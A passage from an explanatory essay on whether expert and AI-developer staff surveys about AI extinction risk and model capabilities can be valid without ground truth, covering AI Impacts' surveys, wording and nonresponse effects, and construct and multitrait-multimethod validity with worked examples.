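# Validity of expert and staff surveys on AI risk when no ground truth exists

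## What these surveys ask and why the answers cannot be scored

Surveys on AI risk ask people who know artificial intelligence well how likely a disaster is, or how close a particular model has come to a dangerous ability. An expert survey polls people chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks, most of whom do not work for the developer concerned. In a staff survey, a developer surveys its own employees about its own models. In both kinds of survey, most questions have no available ground truth, meaning a known correct answer against which to score the responses.

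Two examples show the range of questions these surveys ask. In 2023 the organisers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a repeated survey of AI researchers whose method is described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, asked respondents how likely they thought it that progress in AI would end in human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. For its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked 16 technical staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act). Anthropic reported that none of them did.

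The researchers were judging what will happen to humanity, while the staff were judging a junior colleague's job. Nobody can score either set of answers as right or wrong, for reasons that only partly overlap.

### Four reasons why the truth is missing

The most obvious obstacle is time. The extinction question has no deadline, and another version of it sets the limit at a hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a nearer date, 2040, and surveys outside experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record on forecasts that have already come due. Some of its questions will be answerable by then, such as how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. But those answers will come too late for anyone deciding now whether to release a model or pass a law.

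Other events happen only once, or would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, that result is compatible with 5%, but also with 0.01% or 30%. Extinction forecasts can be scored only while people are still alive, so the lowest forecast always gets the best score, however great the danger really was. For example, the Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Since the outcome for extinction is 0 whenever anyone can calculate the score, a researcher who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.0025, one who said 50% gets 0.25, and one who said zero gets none. Disempowerment might leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but they would have to wait a very long time to confirm that it was permanent.

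The answers can differ widely, with no outcome to check them against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of doom ranging from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% from the researchers on nearly the same question. The gap is unsurprising, since the audience had chosen to attend and answered in bands, on slightly different wording, more than two years later. But we can't tell from any event to date which figure is closer to the truth.

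Some answers depend on a comparison that nobody observed. The usual example is uplift, the gain in speed or value of work from using an AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a newer Claude model, as without access to any AI. These employees did not also do the same projects in the same weeks without AI, so there was no output to compare. The same comparison was missing from a survey of AI users by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its median respondents reported a threefold gain in speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the measure.

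Counting output does not fill the gap. Anthropic also found that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged its AI research to be significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. A fourfold gain in personal output and a less than twofold gain in the pace of research can both be true, since they are different quantities, but neither can be checked because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare with.

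An experiment can supply part of the missing comparison. If researchers randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, the difference in averages estimates the effect for those tasks and tools, but not for a whole company over a year. Conditional forecasts have a related weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, that forecast cannot be scored.

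The last obstacle is that people who disagree about what a word covers cannot agree on whether the thing has happened. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, used "catastrophe" to cover more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. A loss of more than $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe but would not settle the question about extinction. The word "doom" has a similar problem, since according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* some people use it to mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment.

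"Replacing a researcher" is also ambiguous, though it sounds more concrete. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, but its staff pointed out that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself. Whether a model "replaces" a junior researcher depends on which kind of work one thinks defines the job. Several of the 16 respondents had at first given a different answer, which Anthropic attributed partly to their having an easier or different threshold in mind.

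The fourfold figure has the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it in a strong sense, in which AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without any AI. The author thinks this is very unlikely but, if convinced, would cut their median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from four years to about 1.3 years. If the employees meant something weaker, they and the author may not disagree about the facts. Waiting won't resolve that ambiguity, so surveyors need to define "four times as productive" before they ask.

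Most real questions face more than one of these obstacles. Anthropic's staff were asked what the model *could* become within three months with better tooling. If nobody builds that tooling, their answers can't be checked even after the three months have passed.

### Who answers

AI researchers in general are the broadest group. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues. These researchers know how the technology works and have seen which hard problems in their own specialities were solved and which were not. Most of them have not studied its dangers, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some of the risk also depends on how a pathogen spreads or how a government behaves in a crisis, and people learn little about either by publishing on machine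 learning. Researchers outside the leading companies also cannot see the models still in development there.

Outside risk specialists know more about how AI could cause harm. MIT's panel drew on staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, government policymakers and people who manage AI risk in banks and other large companies. But outside specialists know less about what happens inside AI developers, because they work largely from what the companies publish. Even privileged access has limits. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, the company gave it the staff survey questions and other unpublished material, but only summaries of the conversations in which some employees had revised their answers.

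Unlike the other respondents, developers' staff use a model on real work before release and know where it breaks down. They cannot see how people outside the company will use it, what rival companies have in training, or how outside institutions will respond. They may also have used the model only briefly. Anthropic noted that some of the use its 16 respondents described was of versions earlier than the final one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is especially doubtful that staff can judge the upper limit of what a model they have hardly used might do with better tooling.

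The groups overlap slightly, since a survey of published researchers will reach some who work for developers. Even a respondent with all three vantage points would not know the outcome.

### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and validity

A measurement can be reliable without being accurate. Suppose a man weighs 70 kilos and his bathroom scale reads 73 five mornings in a row. The scale is reliable because repeated measurements give the same answer, but it is inaccurate because that answer is three kilos above his true weight.

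Now give him a second scale that wobbles. Its readings scatter around 70, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of two kilos. Statisticians split the average squared error of any measurement into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the constant part of the error, and variance measures the scatter. The first scale has a mean squared error of 3² + 0 = 9 and the second has 0 + 2² = 4, so the second is more accurate even though it is less reliable. Averaging many readings from the second scale would reduce its error further, but a thousand readings from the first would still average 73.

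Repeating or rewording a survey's questions can show a good deal about how reliable the answers are, but it cannot reveal a constant error. Finding one requires a known correct answer to compare against, which these surveys lack. METR found the answers to its survey of AI users broadly consistent with one another and saw reason to remove only 3% of respondents for anomalies, but it still gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains respondents reported.

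A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. If she gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Checking this requires many outcomes, so a single question about extinction cannot show whether anyone is calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not be useful. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. METR uses the word more loosely when it doubts, after running randomised trials with software developers, that people are calibrated about AI's effects on their own work. It means that the gain people report may not match the gain measured in a trial.

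Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of an answer, so the same instrument can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. A man can use a scale that always reads three kilos high to check whether he has lost two kilos since May, because the error cancels out in the subtraction. He can't use it to decide whether a ladder will bear his weight. Even an accurate scale wouldn't measure whether he is fit, because fitness is a different construct, the technical word for what a measurement is meant to capture.

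The trend in survey answers may be wrong as well as the level. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If they overestimated by the same factor each time, the relative increase would be accurate even though every figure was too high. But they gave all three numbers in the same survey, recalling the first and predicting the last, and people may not misjudge the past, present and future by the same factor.

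### Where the answers enter decisions

These problems matter because people act on the answers. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. According to METR, the company based that rating mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because its models had reached the ceiling of most of the tests meant to measure the same ability. METR agreed with the rating based on other evidence, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish it.

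Expert surveys also feed into rankings of risks for policy. MIT's experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and the study's organisers argue that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a probability that high as intolerable. The argument for mandatory measures would be a good deal weaker if the same experts had meant 1% when they wrote 10%.

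European rules also allow this sort of evidence. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists "expert interviews and/or panels" among the methods for gathering information about a risk, but does not require that particular method. Companies that sign the code must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, and may use forecasts and surveys to do so. They must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, and may proceed with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. An expert's guess can therefore become part of the case for releasing a model.

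The code also requires a safety margin, and the uncertainties a company should allow for when setting it include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A weather service can look up how accurate its past forecasts were, but there is no such record for estimates of the probability of extinction, and very little for predictions of what a model might do with tools nobody has built.

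## What a survey answer can be taken to show

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked a new round of AI researchers its extinction question, and the median answer was 10%. That number can be read as a fact about researchers, that at least half of those who answered put the chance at 10% or higher, or as an estimate of the risk itself. Readers can easily move from the first reading to the second, but the two need different evidence, and almost everything a survey organiser can check is evidence only of what researchers believe.

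### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure things like anxiety. An employer can check a typing test by watching how fast people type at work, but nobody can observe anxiety directly to check a questionnaire score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The tester first writes down a theory of how anxiety relates to other things, for instance that people feel more of it before an operation than a month afterwards. The tester then measures those things and checks whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl called the predicted relations a nomological network. If a prediction fails, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

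The psychologist Samuel Messick argued from the 1980s that validity covers what people do with a score as well as what they conclude from it. On this view, the 10% figure might be good enough to support a statement about researchers' opinions but far too weak to set a legal limit on risk. Messick also wanted testers to consider the harm that follows when people misread a score.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set a simpler and stricter condition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a measure is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. Correlation alone isn't enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but measuring their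 feet doesn't measure their reading. The drawback of the condition is that applying it requires working out how the scores come about, which is often the hardest part.

Researchers' beliefs have a fair chance of meeting both standards. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely should give a similar answer when the question changes slightly, and should want more work on safety. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, 72% of the researchers surveyed in 2024 wanted more or much more research on AI safety. A sharper test would check whether these were the same people who gave the high probabilities. AI Impacts also had test respondents talk aloud while they took the survey, which gives some evidence about how their beliefs turned into answers.

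Numerical survey answers are open to doubt because respondents may not have held their belief as a number before being asked. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton is clearly worried, but 10% may not express his worry any better than 5% or 20% would.

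If the construct is the risk itself, both standards are much harder to meet. Cronbach and Meehl's method would need a theory of what else we should observe today if the risk were 10% rather than 0.1%, and there is no agreed theory of that kind. The causal condition is also hard to meet, because the risk affects researchers' answers only so far as it has already shaped the evidence they have seen. If researchers in two possible worlds had seen exactly the same experiments by December 2024, they would give the same answers, even if advanced AI turned out to be easy to control in one world and almost impossible to control in the other.

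The danger of future AI may have shaped researchers' estimates to some extent, through a shared cause. Low pressure moves a barometer's needle today and also tends to bring rain tomorrow. Similarly, whatever would make future AI dangerous may already show up in current models and push researchers' estimates upwards. But someone has to demonstrate that connection. Meteorologists could demonstrate theirs from records of past weather, and there is no such record for extinction.

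A steady number can also arise without any such connection. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 language models from 33 developers were asked AI Impacts' question, their answers converged on 10%. The paper warns that these are not independent judgements, because the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the models' 10% is partly a copy of earlier survey results.

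Better survey methods would not show whether respondents' beliefs are right. If everyone AI Impacts invited had answered honestly, we would know the group's median belief exactly, but we would have no more reason than before to think it was right.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from one round to the next. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

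Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Year of answers | Respondents | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
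|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5%, 5% and 10% on three questions | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5%, 5%, 10% and 5% on four questions | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

Some years have several medians because AI Impacts words the question in different ways. In one question, it asks for the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The headline figures come from another question, about extinction or disempowerment, which has three variants that AI Impacts assigns at random. The general variant is about future AI advances causing that outcome, another adds a limit of 100 years, and the third is about human inability to control advanced AI causing it.

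Comparing the variants tests whether respondents are reasoning about probabilities. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so nobody should give extinction by that route a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2023 medians of 10% for the loss-of-control variant and 5% for the general one. Different people answered each variant, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the more specific wording brought a concrete danger to mind.

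Medians also jump when people answer in round numbers. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three variants in 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The margin of error on the 51% is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true share among researchers willing to answer could have been just under half, which would have put the median below 10%. "Half of researchers say 10%" accurately describes the 2024 answers, but the change in the median is far from enough to show that researchers have become twice as worried.

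A list of medians may not be a forecast that any one person could hold. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probabilities in the 2016 survey for five possible effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, but the five options cover every case, so one person's probabilities would have to add up to 100%.

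The spread of answers matters more for anyone who wants to read the number as the risk. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Whatever the true risk is, it differs by a factor of at least five from either 1% or 25%, so at least a quarter of the respondents are wrong by that much. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' FAQ that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds, correctly, that this doesn't show whether their combined judgement is any good, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, though nothing in the answers shows that they do.

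The 2024 sample also leaves out some of the people best placed to know. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Other sources don't fill that gap. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one put the chance of extinction at about a half and another at 10% or more. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

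It is hard to tell which way sampling biases the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that these surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful could well give higher estimates of both its benefits and its dangers.

### How much the wording matters

The largest wording effect in the survey concerns dates. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and in 2024 researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When researchers were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the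 first, but it was 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, between 2047 and 2116.

Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of it. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a judge, and "task" a piece of office work. The gap is a problem for both readings, whatever the reason for it. If a researcher's answer moves by half a century when the wording changes, the survey isn't simply recording a date the researcher already had in mind. If the two questions describe nearly the same event, at most one of the dates can be a good guide to when it will happen.

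The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found a similar problem elsewhere in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence. thezvi objects that machines which already do everything better, using a completely different architecture, would be vastly better from the first day. But "better" could also mean a narrow lead, so respondents and thezvi may have had different machines in mind. The answers don't show which kind respondents meant.

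Surveys also define the same term differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2016 AI Impacts survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher bar. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 in the earlier survey and 2061 in the later one. Because the definitions differ, the later date does not show that experts had grown more cautious.

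The most important ambiguity in the extinction question is the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts included it to cover outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes. The question did not ask about extinction separately, so headlines that present the 10% as the chance of extinction are inaccurate.

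The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of a full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

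One explanation is that people who rarely deal with small probabilities use 5% to mean "very unlikely". Grace doubts this in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a tiny chance. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily better.

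Her last point applies to both formats. Lightning odds may lower people's answers, but a percentage box may also raise them, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100. Without a known answer, no one can say which format distorts less. Her argument about whole numbers is persuasive for researchers who gave 10% or more, but it doesn't show that they would give the same answers in the other format. AI Impacts already assigns questions at random, so it could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a few hundred respondents.

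### The people who did not answer

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 round did not respond. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results suffer from nonresponse bias. Critics raised this concern about the 2023 round, in which 15% of those invited took part. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them much more, perhaps $100 each. An organiser replied that $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate the year before. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked for a numerical estimate of the bias.

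A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else, and that they make up a share *s* of the respondents. Their share *p* of all the people invited is then:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

In 2024, 51% of the researchers who responded to the AI Impacts survey were worried. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the worried share of everyone invited falls to about 34%, and the median estimate for the whole group drops below 10%. For the worried share to be as low as 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond. A moderate response bias could therefore change the headline median, but serious concern would be rare among the invited researchers only if the bias were extreme.

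Grace considers a bias on that scale highly implausible. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have accepted or declined because of their views on extinction. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. The median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI.

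She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that a few researchers stay away because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Other differences in response rates bias the results in opposite directions. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave a higher median risk.

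The dropout figures are reassuring about people who opened the survey, but most of those invited never opened it. The main reason to think the topic didn't influence their decision is that the invitation was vague about it. Some may still have guessed the topic, because the invitation linked to past surveys and some researchers recognise the organisers' names.

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much a result can depend on who responds. It covered four groups, two of which had attended conferences that the survey's organisers had run or hosted. Those two groups had response rates of 49% and 65%, and their average probabilities of an "existential catastrophe" if high-level machine intelligence came about were 18% and 24%. Among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, 10% responded and the average was 6%. Among the hundred most cited AI authors, 29% responded and the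 average was 8%. The overall average was 18% largely because 115 of the 170 responses came from the two conference groups.

Müller and Bostrom also wrote again to a random selection of non-respondents and pressed them to answer, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule this out. The method is still a good one, and with more money and persistence, researchers could follow up with a few hundred non-respondents and compare their answers with those of the original respondents.

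*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems at first to show that AI Impacts has badly misjudged what researchers think. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, chosen at random from a large online collection, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked in an open question what one thing worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

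O'Donovan and colleagues have no stronger claim to represent researchers than Grace does. They did not pay respondents, and they report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts every survey started. Grace puts their rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses they analysed. Her own rate of 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%, about half of hers.

The two results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. A researcher can give extinction a 10% probability and still worry most about false information, which is already causing trouble. AI Impacts' own respondents showed the same pattern in 2024, when 83% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The 3% is still good evidence against citing the 10% to show that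 extinction is researchers' main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach on more basic grounds. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The first objection is harder to answer than the one about variety, which is overstated because AI Impacts publishes the whole spread of answers.

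### Whether the probabilities have any basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that probability estimates of AI existential risk give governments no useful information about it. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the premise that when a state restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. Someone else's hunch is not such a reason, so a probability needs a justification that others can examine.

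The next premise is that there are only three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because it has records of many thousands of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. Species that humans have wiped out and earlier technologies that people feared would give very different answers if used as reference classes, and neither is much like AI.

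The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids without having seen one destroy a civilisation, because they know how asteroids move and how often those of different sizes hit Earth. No comparable theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that it ends humanity. People have made detailed arguments about how that could happen, but they have to estimate the probability of each step by judgement.

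The third way is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person's judgement deserves weight when they have shown skill at the kind of question involved, and that nobody can show this for rare and unprecedented events. The arithmetic supports them, because we would need to watch for roughly 300 comparable events to tell a forecaster who rightly says 1% from one who rightly says 0.01%. If none of them happened, 1% would begin to look doubtful, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is only about 5%. A good record on elections and inflation doesn't settle whether the same person can tell 1% from 0.01% for a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. It doesn't follow that the risk is low, because their argument removes the support for low estimates as much as for high ones.

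Grace gives two replies to this kind of objection in AI Impacts' FAQ. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. This reply seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's premises don't count against it, because it relies only on what researchers believe.

Her second argument is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to speed up a technology or to regulate it carefully already rests on some view of how large the benefits and harms will be, even if no minister states it. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This argument does depend on the survey answers being evidence about the risk. Researchers would have to guess better than ministers on this question, and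 no one has shown that they do. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and would rather people responded with more careful analysis than acted on the exact numbers.

A government can also look for measures that make sense across most of the range. One reader of Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, an effort to make the chance many times smaller. The difference would matter a great deal if the real choice were between 2% and 1 in 20 million, and the experiment with lightning odds makes it hard to rule out that possibility from survey answers alone.

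Survey answers can depend on the policies respondents expect, a problem that better forecasters would not remove. A researcher may put the risk at 2% because they expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. If a minister then cites the 2% as a reason not to regulate, the resulting policy would remove the regulation that the estimate assumed. AI Impacts' three question variants don't specify what policy respondents should assume, so two researchers who agree completely about the technology could give different answers because they expect different laws.

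## Convergent and discriminant validity

When there is no outcome to check answers against, agreement between a developer's staff and a panel of outsiders can support a rating of a model as dangerous, but it isn't enough by itself. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set two requirements for a measurement. Different methods of measuring the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should not simply rise and fall together (discriminant validity). The second requirement matters here because two groups who rate everything as dangerous will always seem to confirm each other.

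### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske started from the fact that every score depends on both a construct, which they called a trait, and the method used to measure it. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method rather than the construct. For example, employees who find a new model impressive might rate it as more dangerous in every respect, including those they have never tested.

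In an invented example, a developer's staff and an outside panel each rate the same 40 models for two risks, loss of control and misuse. This produces four lists of 40 ratings, one for each combination of group and risk. The matrix shows the correlation between each pair of lists. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to do so.

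| | Staff: loss of control | Staff: misuse | Panel: loss of control | Panel: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: loss of control | (0.80) | | | |
| Staff: misuse | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Panel: loss of control | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Panel: misuse | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between a list and a repeat of the same measurement. In the top left block (staff survey only) and the bottom right block (panel only), the 0.70 is the correlation between different risks rated by the same group. In the bottom left block, the 0.50s are the correlations between the two groups' ratings of the same risk, which Campbell and Fiske called the validity diagonal. The 0.40s are the correlations between one group's ratings of a risk and the other group's ratings of a different risk.

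Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a matrix:

1. Ratings of the same risk by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. The 0.50 passes.
2. They should correlate more strongly than ratings of different risks by different methods. The 0.50 passes narrowly, against 0.40.
3. They should correlate more strongly than ratings of different risks by the same method. The 0.50 fails, against 0.70.
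4. The risks should be related in the same pattern whichever method one looks at. This needs at least three risks, since two risks have only one correlation between them.

The example fails because method variance outweighs the differences between the two risks. Ratings of different risks by different groups correlate at 0.40. The correlation is 0.10 higher when the risk is the same and 0.30 higher when the group is the same, so who gave the rating matters three times as much as which risk they rated. A regulator who used the staff's loss-of-control ratings to measure that specific risk would mostly be measuring the staff's general impression of each model.

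A real link between the risks wouldn't explain the gap. A very capable model may well be more dangerous in both ways, but that should also raise the correlation between staff ratings of one risk and panel ratings of the other, which is only 0.40. The main exception would be if staff have seen abilities that the panel hasn't, and those abilities make both risks worse. The staff's two ratings would then correlate because of what they know, and the matrix can't distinguish that from a bias that only the staff have.

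The 0.50 correlation may also overstate validity. Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible, but a staff survey and an outside panel both collect written opinions. If both groups misjudge models in the same way, their shared error raises the correlation.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

Random error weakens correlations, so two methods may look as if they disagree when one of them is merely noisy. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

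corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between two measures, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. The result estimates how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained random error. With the reliabilities in the table, the 0.50 becomes 0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.625, and the 0.70 becomes 0.875. The order of the correlations stays the same because every measure in the example is equally reliable.

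The comparison changes if the panel is much noisier than the staff. With a panel reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation across the groups becomes 0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.79. The corrected correlation between the staff's two ratings is still 0.875, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to less than 0.09. Most of what looked like method variance in the staff survey would then be noise in the panel. Surveyors can estimate reliability by asking the same people again a few weeks later. They can also split the panel at random and correlate the average ratings of the two halves, though this understates the reliability of the full panel.

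The formula assumes the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. That is doubtful when one person rates both risks in a single sitting, because a bad mood or a misread scale can affect both answers. If the noisy panel's ratings of the two risks still correlated at 0.70, the corrected figure would be 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.40, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Such a result means the errors are related or the reliability estimate is too low.

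The correction also does not remove method variance. An employee who is too harsh on every model with a certain writing style will probably be just as harsh next month, so the habit makes the ratings more reliable.

### What there is to correlate

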